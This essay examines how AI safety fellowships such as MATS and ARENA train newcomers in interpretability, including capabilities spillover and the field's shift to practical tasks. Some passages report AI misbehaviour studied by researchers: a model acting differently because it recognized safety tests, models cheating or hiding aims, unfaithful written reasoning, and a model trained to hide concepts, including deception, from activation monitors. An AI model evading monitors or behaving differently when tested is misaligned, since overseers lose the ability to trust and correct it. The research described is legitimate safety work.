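Employers already hire for this ability. Farquhar and Shah wrote that they mostly care how productive an engineer will be with strong coding agents. They allow agents in every engineering interview and expect most candidates who don't use them to fail. The AI Security Institute requires its scientists and engineers to be able to supervise agents and verify their work.

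Some of the skills a fellowship teaches are therefore losing value quickly. An AI agent can use TransformerLens commands, write patching code and repeat a test across every layer. The ability to tell whether a result is true and to choose a question worth asking should stay valuable for longer. MATS described research taste as perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to develop.

People have usually acquired research taste by doing the work that agents are taking over. In 2024 yams and colleagues described Iterators as learning to judge research by running many experiments and discussing them with others. An experienced Iterator can confidently predict how an experiment will turn out. With agents, a newcomer could see more results in a month than an earlier fellow saw in a whole program, but might learn little from only reading the agent's summaries. Mentors could ask fellows to write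 down a prediction before each run and explain any surprise afterwards, which would give them some of the same practice without requiring them to write the code.

Programs also respond to employers with a delay. After the 2024 interviews, MATS decided to favor Iterators in selection. A fellow who started in early 2025 and stayed for a six-to-twelve-month extension would have been looking for work between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, by which time employers were planning for fewer junior Iterators. MATS could hardly have predicted this, since the 2024 interviewees had disagreed about what the field would need later. Any program that selects people for current vacancies risks demand changing before they look for work.

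Demand for interpretability researchers could still grow. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, and people can often spot a problem by reading it. Google DeepMind's safety team is preparing for models whose reasoning people can no longer read, partly by extending interpretability to architectures that reason in internal numbers. If such models become common, companies will need more people who can work out what happens inside them, even if agents run most of the experiments.

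## Whether training newcomers in interpretability speeds up AI capabilities

The companies that hire interpretability researchers also build the systems those researchers are trying to make safe. Critics therefore worry about capabilities spillover, in which safety research, or training people to do it, helps make AI more powerful. If dangerous AI arrives sooner as a result, everyone working on safety has less time.

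Interpretability training can speed up capabilities through published findings, which may give engineers ideas for better models, or through former fellows, who may take jobs building them. Most of the public debate has been about findings. Training programs have more effect through what their graduates do next, because a newcomer's first project rarely changes a field.

### Induction heads and H3

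The standard example of a finding that helped capabilities is the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Alex" appears again in a text that has already mentioned Alex Hart, they make the model more likely to predict "Hart" next. A head in an early layer marks each word with the word before it. A head in a later layer then finds the word marked "Alex", which is "Hart", and copies it. Researchers at Anthropic argued in 2022 that this mechanism explains most of a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

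Later that year, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this work to design a partial replacement for attention. Attention compares every word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model instead keeps a fixed-size running summary, so its computation grows almost in proportion to the length. But existing state space models were worse at predicting language, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

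They gave small two-layer models a pair of tests. In the induction head test, a special symbol appears somewhere in a string of letters, and when it appears again the model has to name the letter that followed it the first time. Associative recall requires the model to remember several pairs: after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is 2. The existing state space models failed the induction head test and made many mistakes on the other. Fu and colleagues then designed a new layer, H3, to pass both. This is how it can solve the example:

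1. A short-term memory holds the previous symbol. When the layer reads "2", this memory contains "a".
2. In the part of the layer assigned to "a", this opens a gate, and "2" passes into a long-term memory.
3. The long-term memory keeps "2" while the layer reads the other pairs.
4. The final "a" opens a second gate, and the layer outputs "2".

The short-term memory does the same job as the early attention head that marks each word with its predecessor.

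Fu and colleagues also trained language models of about 125 million parameters and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| Design | Induction head test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
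| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

H3 passed the tests and nearly matched the transformer at predicting text, so the tests had apparently identified a real weakness. But they were an imperfect guide, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both and still predicted text better. When the models included two ordinary attention layers, H3's lead over Gated State Spaces shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2, presumably because the attention layers could do the recall themselves. All the larger models that Fu and colleagues trained, up to 2.7 billion parameters, included attention layers.

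H3 had other sources too. The associative recall test came from a 2016 paper on a different kind of memory, and the gates came from linear attention, an older variant of attention that needs less compute. Much of the work on H3 went into running state space models faster on GPUs, which is unrelated to interpretability. The designers mainly learned from induction heads exactly what the older models could not do.

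### H3's descendants

Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, soon helped design a more successful model, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023). It simplified H3's layout and made what the model keeps or discards from memory depend on each input. The induction head task partly motivated the design, and Mamba could solve it on sequences of more than a million tokens. A Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

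Developers have since used related designs in some of the largest open models. One such design is Gated DeltaNet, which its developers presented as an improvement on Mamba's second version. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models use three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of full attention, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended Gated DeltaNet into Kimi Delta Attention, which Kimi (2026) then used to build K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

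Work on induction heads therefore influenced K3, but only distantly. Gated DeltaNet also builds on linear attention and a 2021 design called DeltaNet, neither of which depended on induction heads. Later designs have not all kept the part of H3 that most resembles an induction head, its short-term memory. This memory is a form of short convolution, a component that mixes each word with the few before it. *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues, 2026) describes such components as standard in Mamba and DeltaNet, but the newer Mamba-3 does without them.

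Recall tests have lasted better. Sieberling and colleagues used a harder version of associative recall to motivate their change to the transformer, which lets it reach the same performance with about a quarter less computing.

The H3 example looked weaker in 2023 than it does now. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an essay from September 2023, presented H3 as real evidence for a worry that had been mostly theoretical. Lawrence Chan replied that, as far as he knew, no advance credited to interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model, because attempts to build extra structure into networks rarely keep working at larger scale. That reply is out of date, since H3's descendants now work at very large scale. A better reply is that K3's designers could probably have reached a similar method without H3, since many other researchers were working on more efficient attention.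 Nobody can check this, and Chan had also warned that a single idea that did keep working at scale could have a very large effect.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

Concern about H3 had already prompted Chan and Marius Hobbhahn to write *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* in 2023. They described three ways the research could advance AI capabilities. Trying to make a network easier to understand might also make it better at its task, though they knew of no case of this happening. A finding might inspire a new design, as with H3 and a successor, Hyena. Interpretability tools might also help developers test changes to a model faster.

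Hobbhahn and Chan thought that existing interpretability work had produced very few capability gains, but this did not reassure them much. They expected interpretability to become useful for capabilities and safety at about the same rate, so it might have produced few gains only because it did not yet work well. One researcher they consulted thought that solving alignment would take enough understanding to write a program as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that such understanding would probably lead to much more powerful models.

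Hobbhahn and Chan advised researchers to choose their audience according to the risk. They suggested showing a fundamental insight about how networks work to a few trusted people first, but publishing another example of a known kind of circuit freely. They told beginners without a mentor not to worry much about a first project. Neel Nanda agreed, and thought that newcomers often became needlessly stressed about this. He cared more about which research people chose to do, and did not want the field to give high status to making models stronger.

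Others disagreed about how open the field should be. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a large interpretability community whose members shared results with each other but not with the wider world. Stephen Casper pointed out that many methods for making networks more interpretable also make them perform worse, and he considered this an extra reason to publish those methods.

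In the discussion of the H3 essay, one critic argued that a shared insight will mostly help capabilities work, because improving capabilities is easier than solving alignment and employs far more people. Another commenter replied that this does not follow. If a problem is easy because it has many solutions, one more may add little, while people stuck on a hard problem may gain a great deal from a single workable idea. For instance, engineers with 50 promising ideas and time to test ten lose little by never hearing of a 51st, unless it is one of the best.

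The critic suggested that interpretability researchers focus on what models value, and cited Alexander Turner's work on activation engineering as a good example. But in a separate discussion, another person suggested that Anthropic's related steering techniques might have helped capabilities. If people disagree this much about a method they can already examine, a mentor will struggle to predict which projects are safe to publish.

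### The rocket analogy

One essay compares interpretability to the space race. Its author suggests that the American space program took 4.4 percent of the federal budget at its peak for a military reason, since landing a rocket at a chosen place on the moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The author suspects that interpretability has grown for a similar reason. AI companies can use it to find inefficiencies in their models, while the researchers believe they are doing pure safety work.

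The analogy has historical problems. One commenter noted that launch vehicles took less than half of the Apollo budget, and that NASA tended to modify military rockets, rather than the military adapting NASA's.

The main objection was that the effect on capabilities is hard to find. The commenter who attributed interpretability's popularity to quick and visible progress did not think it had yet led to any major capabilities advance that would not have happened otherwise. An opponent answered that Chris Olah's explanations of neural networks had shaped how a huge number of people think about deep learning and had probably improved many of their decisions. This claim is plausible but almost impossible to measure. It also gives the analogy little support, because companies have little commercial reason to pay for general insights that their competitors can read for free.

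Commercial interest in interpretability is now more visible. Goodfire's valuation shows that investors expect the technique to be useful to paying customers, but the valuation is not evidence that interpretability has made any leading model more powerful.

Another participant argued that AI companies support interpretability streams and internships partly because the trainees may later do ordinary machine learning work, and that newcomers choose the subject partly because it qualifies them for well-paid jobs. A second participant found the claim about newcomers plausible but doubted that Google DeepMind supports Nanda's stream to hire people for capabilities work. Neither had data on how many trainees go on to capabilities work.

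### Alumni in capabilities work

Ryan Kidd's *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023) lists three criticisms of programs like his, including that they encourage talented people who end up furthering capabilities. Kidd calls the concerns real and important.

The best available figure comes from MATS's 2024 survey, in which only one of the 72 respondents was working on capabilities. But about 85 alumni did not reply, and people who had left safety had less reason to answer a survey from a safety program. If one in five of the 85 nonrespondents worked on capabilities, the true share would have been about 11 percent.

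By MATS's later figure, 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, so at most roughly 20 percent work on capabilities, and some of the remainder presumably have jobs outside AI. Neither figure is broken down by research topic, so they don't show whether interpretability fellows move into capabilities more often than other fellows.

Job categories also hide some of the problem. An alumnus on Anthropic's interpretability team counts as a safety researcher but works for a company that sells AI models. In the comments on Hobbhahn and Chan's essay, one outsider guessed that colleagues' enthusiasm for more capable models puts considerable pressure on that team, while another guessed that the team chose its research almost independently. If the first is right, a survey of job titles alone will miss part of the spillover.

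ARENA tries to prevent the problem through admissions. Its two main selection criteria are technical ability, especially in Python, and how likely an applicant is to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development. ARENA acknowledges that it teaches skills that apply to both. It also advertises in relatively narrow channels, such as the 80,000 Hours job board and its own mailing list, to reach people who already know something about AI safety.

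The rule probably helps, but applicants can easily work out which answer ARENA wants. At the end of the summer 2026 course, all but one of the participants planned a career in AI safety, and the other was going into work that combines AI safety with biosecurity. Participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them had risen from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. They gave these answers on the last day of the course, so ARENA would need to ask them again in two or three years to find out how many had moved to capabilities.

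### A calculation of the net effect

The number of alumni in capabilities work is not enough to judge a program, because some of them would have gone there anyway. The program may also have drawn others away from it. A simple formula includes both effects:

net effect = (*S*₁ − *S*₀) × *b* − (*C*₁ − *C*₀) × *h*

*S*₁ and *C*₁ are the numbers of trainees who end up working in safety and in capabilities. *S*₀ and *C*₀ are how many of the same people would have ended up in each field without the program. *b* is the good one person does in a year of safety work, and *h* is the harm one person does in a year of capabilities work.

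Here are two invented cases with 100 trainees each:

| | Safety without the program | Safety with it | Capabilities without the program | Capabilities with it | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program draws people away from capabilities | 50 | 80 | 10 | 4 | 30*b* + 6*h* |
| Program sends people into capabilities | 50 | 80 | 2 | 12 | 30*b* − 10*h* |

In the first case, the program does good no matter how harmful capabilities work is. In the second, it does good only if the harm done by one capabilities worker is less than three times the good done by one safety worker.

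MATS's data cannot show which case is closer to the truth. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 21 percent of scholars said they might otherwise have spent that winter at a technology company outside alignment. Some of those jobs would have advanced AI and others would not, so *C*₀ could be anywhere from 0 to 21 in 100, while *C*₁ could be from about 1 to 20. The program may therefore have removed up to 20 people in 100 from capabilities work or added up to 20. This range is rough because *C*₀ is based on plans for one winter and *C*₁ on later careers in other cohorts.

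The value of *b* relative to *h* is just as uncertain. One argument for a high *b* is that safety is the smaller field, so each additional person matters more. A commenter who credited this argument to Kidd illustrated it with invented numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a program that sends 500 trainees into each field would improve the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1.

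This result holds even if the extra capabilities researchers bring dangerous AI closer. Suppose dangerous AI takes 50,000 person-years of capabilities work. Without the program, 10,000 capabilities researchers get there in five years, during which 1,000 safety researchers do 5,000 person-years of work. With the program, 10,500 capabilities researchers get there in about 4.8 years, during which 1,500 safety researchers do about 7,100 person-years of work. The calculation assumes that safety work is useful and that researchers in each field are interchangeable. A few exceptional engineers could speed up capabilities much more than the same number of typical researchers.

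Critics of interpretability, such as Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, would set *b* low for people who stay in the field. In the second case above, suppose each person in capabilities work does 1 unit of harm and each person in interpretability does only 0.2 units of good. The program then does 6 units of good and 10 units of harm, so it is harmful overall.

If interpretability does not work well, its findings are unlikely to help capabilities much either, as Hobbhahn and Chan expected. The risk that its trainees speed up capabilities would remain about as serious, however, because someone who has learned to program, run experiments and understand transformers can use those skills to build stronger models even if interpretability never produces anything useful for safety.

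### Other training in machine learning

Casper thought that the risks of basic research are not unique to interpretability, and neither are the risks of training newcomers. ARENA teaches two other skills that companies selling AI agents want. Its reinforcement learning week includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI companies use to make their models helpful, and its evaluations week covers designing and building a language model agent. In summer 2026, participants' average confidence that they could implement the first, given some ready-made code, rose from 4.6 to 8.5 out of 10, and their confidence in the second rose from 4.5 to 8.3.

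The participant in the rocket discussion who worried about hiring thought interpretability prepares people to be standard machine learning engineers more than any other kind of alignment research does. Daniel Tan's doubts about how much engineering he had learned suggest otherwise. MATS's selection data also give the claim little support, since interpretability streams weighted software engineering less than control and oversight streams did.

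The skills that defenders of interpretability projects consider most transferable, such as designing good control experiments and distrusting neat results, are valuable to any research team, including one working on capabilities. Defenders cannot consistently claim that these skills carry over to all of AI safety but are of little use in building stronger models.

Moving places from interpretability to reinforcement learning would probably not reduce this kind of spillover, and might increase it. Moving them to governance would reduce it, but would also mean training fewer technical safety researchers. Within technical subjects, a program has more control over whom it admits and which jobs it helps them find.

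## How programs have moved away from interpretability since 2024

In 2024 MATS decided that mechanistic interpretability was taking up too much of its program. The share of its scholars working on interpretability then fell from 44 percent in winter 2023–24 to 23 percent a year later. ARENA has added other subjects to its course but still spends a week on interpretability. Some interpretability mentors now give fellows projects that have little to do with reverse-engineering a network.

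Rebalancing is any change in how much of a program goes to each research agenda. Staff can rebalance a program by choosing different mentors or changing the curriculum. The mix can also shift without a staff decision, when mentors start doing different research but still call it interpretability. Counts of mentors and streams don't show that kind of change.

### MATS's targets and results

MATS announced its decision in the retrospective on the winter 2023–24 program. It intended to support less mechanistic interpretability and more evaluations, scalable oversight and control. Ryan Kidd then gave targets for summer 2024, and MATS later published a breakdown of the winter 2024–25 cohort:

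| | Winter 2023–24 | Summer 2024 (planned) | Winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% | 23% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% | 31% |
| Evaluations | 18% | 17% | 22% |
| Scholars in the cohort | 63 | About 90 | 77 |
| Scholars in interpretability | About 28 | About 32 | 18 |

The summer plan raised the target for oversight and control by ten points but lowered the target for evaluations by one, despite the stated aim. Kidd explained that the targets depended on which mentors were available as well as on MATS's priorities.

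The plan also reduced interpretability's share without reducing the number of people in it. MATS supported about 90 scholars that summer, so a 35 percent share comes to about 32 people, four more than the winter before. For anyone worried about too few jobs, the number matters more than the share, because trainees compete for a limited number of posts.

MATS's summary of the summer cohort has no breakdown by subject. Of the first 15 papers it lists, five are mainly about interpretability, and three of those are about sparse autoencoders. That one-third share is close to the target, but counting papers is a poor substitute for counting scholars.

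One reader noticed that MATS still had many interpretability mentors for summer 2024. The mentor who had counted about 8 of 23 (35 percent) in mechanistic interpretability for the winter counted 11 of 39 (28 percent) for the summer, and thought the difference might be small. Keeping the winter share would have meant 13 or 14 such mentors, only two or three more. The count of 11 leaves out three mentors whom MATS listed under interpretability. Including them gives 14 of 39, or 36 percent, which is almost exactly Kidd's target for scholars. In summer 2024 MATS was expanding other subjects faster than interpretability, but had not cut it.

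The following winter, interpretability had ten fewer scholars than a year earlier, although the cohort was larger, and oversight and control became the largest subject. MATS says the program "deliberately rebalanced its research portfolio" toward evaluations, oversight and control.

A change in how scholars were classified could explain part of the fall. Kidd's 44 percent was based on scholars' own research, while the later figures are based on their mentor's track, which MATS admits is a coarse label. A scholar who studied a model's internals under a control mentor would be counted under control. But the true share could have stayed at 44 percent only if about 16 of the 59 scholars in other tracks were doing interpretability. Some probably were, but 16 seems too many.

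Interpretability researchers made up 24 of the 86 prospective mentors in MATS's breakdown. If MATS had accepted the same proportion of mentors in every track, it would have had 10 or 11 in interpretability instead of 7, and at its actual average stream sizes they would have had about 34 percent of the scholars. By this rough calculation, interpretability's low acceptance rate accounts for about 11 of the 21 percentage points by which its share fell. The other ten could come from a change in who applied to mentor, smaller interpretability streams or the new way of counting. MATS also decides how many scholars each mentor gets, so its choices may explain well over half of the fall.

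MATS could not have done this in its early days, when it had no surplus of mentors. It accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022, but only 27 percent for the program that began in January 2026.

### Interpretability at MATS in 2026

The most recent counts, for summer 2026, come from MATS's unsigned selection analysis. MATS lists 8 streams in interpretability, 11 in dangerous-capability evaluations, 13 in control and oversight, 2 in security and 1 in a miscellaneous group. It counts one stream, Shard, under both interpretability and control, so the total is 34.

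Interpretability had 24 percent of the streams, or 26 percent with Neel Nanda's, which the analysis leaves out. The analysis also excludes three streams that dropped out. In winter 2024–25, 23 percent of scholars worked on interpretability. MATS seems to have kept interpretability near a quarter of the program, but the comparison is loose because a stream can be one mentor with two fellows or a large group of researchers.

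MATS's program pages support the general picture but don't give each area's share of the program. For autumn 2026, MATS lists interpretability as one of seven areas in its empirical track, alongside control, scalable oversight, evaluations, red-teaming, robustness and model organisms. The 34 streams also don't include some interpretability work outside that track. MATS puts the theory of mechanistic interpretability in a separate theory track. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, takes mathematically strong fellows to work on explaining how networks behave.

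Applicants' interest appears to have evened out too. Interpretability was the most popular subject among applicants in 2024, but in summer 2026 interpretability streams drew 95 fewer people than capability evaluation streams. That count doesn't include Nanda's applicants, and interpretability would be first again if about 100 of them applied to no other interpretability stream.

Nanda's training course makes a bigger difference to how many people learn interpretability. According to DMANET, the summer 2026 course had room for about 32 people. If 24 percent of the 120 fellows worked on interpretability, that would be about 29 people, assuming eight of them came from the course. The other 24 people on the course also received five weeks of training. Counting them, MATS would have trained 144 people, with 53 (37 percent) learning or doing interpretability. MATS can reduce interpretability's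 share of fellowships and still teach it to many newcomers.

Interpretability's share can also fall when a program adds other subjects. MATS's *Autumn 2026* introduces tracks in biosecurity and in founding organizations, for a total of seven. One new stream studies how to stockpile and distribute protective equipment against engineered pathogens. If a program with 80 fellows, 20 of them in interpretability, adds 20 biosecurity fellows, interpretability's share drops from 25 to 20 percent even though it still has 20 fellows. This helps funders who want more biosecurity researchers, but it doesn't address the concern that 20 interpretability researchers are too many.

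### ARENA's curriculum

ARENA changed its curriculum mainly by adding material. In June 2023, the main subjects were transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and training at scale. By the third quarter of 2024, the course included evaluations. In spring 2025, ARENA taught evaluations after reinforcement learning instead of before it, and saw no substantial difference in how participants engaged with either subject.

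In summer 2026, ARENA added a chapter on alignment science by its founder, Callum McDougall, and material on AI control to accompany the evaluations week. It also added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks whether the model's answer is right.

At the same time, ARENA expanded its interpretability material. The new exercises covered:

- linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a piece of information in a model's internal activity;
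- activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's internal activity;
- attribution graphs, diagrams of how a model's internal features contribute to an output.

ARENA gave interpretability one of its three required teaching weeks in spring 2025 and still gave it one in summer 2026, so interpretability's share of the timetable did not fall. The course broadened, but saying ARENA has moved away from interpretability since 2024 would exaggerate the change.

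A participant in summer 2026 suggested that ARENA teach less mechanistic interpretability, given the industry's priorities. ARENA promised to take the feedback on its mechanistic interpretability week seriously but did not announce a cut. The week's popularity gives ARENA a reason to keep it. However, participants most often wanted to add agentic coding, red-teaming, scalable oversight and more AI control, and some also asked for model organisms, jailbreaks or debate. ARENA cannot fit many of these topics into five weeks without shortening something else.

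Participants' enthusiasm does not explain the evaluations week. In spring 2025, 3 of 28 participants named it their favorite part of the curriculum, compared with 8 for interpretability, and it was even less popular in summer 2026. If the course had followed participants' preferences, it would have replaced evaluations with more interpretability or reinforcement learning.

### From reverse engineering to practical tasks

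Some mentors also shifted their research while MATS was changing its mentor lineup. After interviewing Nanda in July 2025, Wiblin wrote that Nanda now considered the ambition of full reverse engineering "probably dead." On December 1, 2025, Nanda announced that his team at Google DeepMind had turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability.

Google DeepMind's team now chooses a safety problem first and then looks for a proxy task, a test on a current model that shows whether the research is making progress. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in safety tests because it recognized them. The team would approach this problem as follows:

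1. Start from a goal that matters for advanced AI, such as being able to tell whether a future model is aligned.
2. Pick an obstacle to that goal. Here, it is that models act differently during tests.
3. Find a current model that does this, and measure how well a method suppresses the behavior.
4. Check that the method worked by reducing the model's recognition of the test, and not through some side effect.

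The team tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new techniques only if those fail. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, sparse autoencoders did no better than the much simpler method of subtracting a single direction.

A proxy task can also test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. Others then tried to discover the goal, and their answer could be clearly judged right or wrong.

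The team still allows projects that begin with curiosity. It aims to explore for two weeks, then looks for a task that would confirm what it has found. If it can't find one, it moves on.

Disappointing results were one reason for the change. Sparse autoencoders still reproduce a model's activity with substantial errors, and the team sees no sign that these will go away. Networks also compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes experiments hard to interpret. The other reason was that newer models do more things worth investigating, such as cheating on their tasks or hiding their aims. The team still regards reverse engineering as one bet among several and did not ask everyone to abandon it. But it argued that an additional interpretability researcher would probably do more good on practical tasks, and a training program faces the same choice for each place it offers.

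This advice depends partly on how soon the work needs to be useful. The team wants results within about ten years and especially values work that would help within two to five. Someone who expects advanced AI to take much longer has less reason to give up on slow projects, though the team thinks frequent tests would speed those up too.

Applicants to MATS heard about the change before the December announcement. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, Nanda told them in 2025 that his interests had changed a fair bit. They could still submit conventional mechanistic interpretability work, but he would hold it to a higher standard. For summer 2026, MATS described his stream as using "whatever is the right tool for the job," including reading a model's written reasoning and editing it to see what changes.

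Some MATS fellows had worked this way earlier. In the winter 2024–25 cohort, Nanda and Arthur Conmy, two of the field's best-known interpretability mentors, supervised a project by Iván Arcuschin and Jett Janiak on whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. They asked a model "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Sometimes it answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such after-the-fact justification was 13 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Anyone who can send questions to a model could run this test, so it would not count as interpretability if the term requires looking inside the network.

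Other fellows in that cohort did look inside networks, but mainly to test whether a safety method was reliable. Max McGuinness and colleagues studied monitors that use a model's internal activity to detect which concepts it is processing. They trained a model to hide harmless topics, such as HTML, from these monitors whenever the prompt included a warning that the topic was being monitored. The model could then also hide deception from monitors it had never encountered in training. The researchers found this weakness in the monitors without needing a full account of the network.

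Other streams still pursue the older ambition. MATS's *Lee Sharkey* page describes projects based on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a network's parameters into simpler parts. Sharkey, now at the startup Goodfire, is not yet confident that this produces the right type of description. Conmy's stream is closer to Nanda's. MATS lists the stream's interests as models that reason in writing, strange behavior in ordinary models, and model organisms.

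Researchers use the labels loosely, so estimates of how many have changed direction are rough. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability. It includes Sharkey among the names associated with that approach, although his stream is one of the clearest examples of the alternative.

### Objections to the practical approach

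Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that the new approach judges research by two incompatible standards: whether researchers have learned how a model works, and whether a method improves a chosen measure, such as how often the model deceives people. Yogesh expects the second to crowd out the first, because improvement on a measure is easier to see.

Suppose one team reduces a model's deception by 80 percent with ten days of work on prompts. Another team spends 30 days studying the model's internals, reduces deception by 75 percent, and learns which part of the network causes it. Judged only by the reduction in deception, the second team wasted its time. If funders and mentors keep choosing projects this way, they will drop the research that produces understanding, even though it might have proved useful later.

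Yogesh's main example is a recent technique in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. Its developers admit that they can't tell which part of the activity led to a description, and that the describing model might describe things that are not there. Yogesh concludes that the technique explains little about the mechanism and may be unsafe to rely on as a monitor. He still sees some use in pragmatic interpretability, but he wants researchers to state which standard they are using.

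A commenter on Google DeepMind's essay objected more broadly that people can hardly ever say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. The argument resembles Richard Ngo's defense of interpretability and has the same weakness. But it does count against a two-week limit on exploration, which is long enough to find a surprising behavior in a model but far too short to develop a new theory of neural networks.

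The critics have a stronger case about the whole field than about fellowships. If every interpretability team adopted the same practical tests, nobody would find out whether a slower approach works. But a fellow has only ten or twelve weeks and may not yet be able to tell a good explanation from an appealing one. Redwood's researchers took months to discover how incomplete the field's explanations were, and a practical task helps a beginner notice such problems sooner.

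Fellows who solve their problem by rewriting prompts also get less practice with model internals, though they still practice designing controls.

### Programs beyond MATS and ARENA

Fewer interpretability places at MATS could have little effect on the total number of people entering the field if other programs expand. SPAR accepted about 300 people in one recent round, roughly three times as many as MATS. In a MATS cohort of 77, interpretability's fall from 44 to 23 percent equals about 16 places. SPAR could offset that by raising interpretability's share of its places by just over five percentage points, though a part-time project trains people less thoroughly than a fellowship.

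MATS's figures cannshow how the mix of subjects changed at SPAR, LASR Labs or the Anthropic Fellows Program. Those programs have different mentors and selection methods, and some of the prospective mentors MATS turned away may have mentored elsewhere. Determining whether newcomers as a whole have moved away from interpretability would require counts of participants by subject from each program for the same years.

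Anthropic's autumn 2026 stream at MATS lists control, scalable oversight, model organisms, model internals, model welfare and security as its subjects. Interpretability, listed as model internals, is one of the six, but the list does not show how many projects each subject has. The stream is also only part of what the company's researchers offer newcomers.

### Why the mix changed

MATS's change was largely deliberate, since MATS announced the direction in advance and then chose mentors to fit it. Its advisors may have independently favored the same mix, but MATS picked those advisors and made the final decisions.

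Disappointing research results are unlikely to explain MATS's original decision to reduce interpretability's share. When MATS set its targets for summer 2024, sparse autoencoders were still one of the field's most exciting techniques. Nanda's team spent much of that year on them and lowered their priority only afterwards. MATS gave the balance between subjects as its reason and did not claim that interpretability had failed. Later disappointments may have helped keep the share down.

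Employers' influence is less clear. MATS's 2024 interviews did not separate demand by research agenda, so they gave MATS no clear reason to prefer control to interpretability. At ARENA, one participant's impression of the industry is weak evidence at most. ARENA says it updates its materials because techniques can become obsolete within months, so new research is a more likely cause of its additions than a survey of job vacancies.

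Mentors caused most of the change in what interpretability fellows do. Nanda and his team changed their minds about reverse engineering because of their results and the behavior of newer models, not because MATS told Nanda to give it up. His fellows' projects changed as a result. MATS could have slowed this by choosing more mentors like Sharkey, but it could not have kept Nanda's stream as it was.

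Streams that cover many subjects give MATS less control over the mix of research topics. In the Anthropic stream, researchers pitch projects at the start of the program, and fellows have about a week to try some out before they state their preferences. MATS can choose how many fellows join that stream, but it cannot know in advance how many will work on interpretability.
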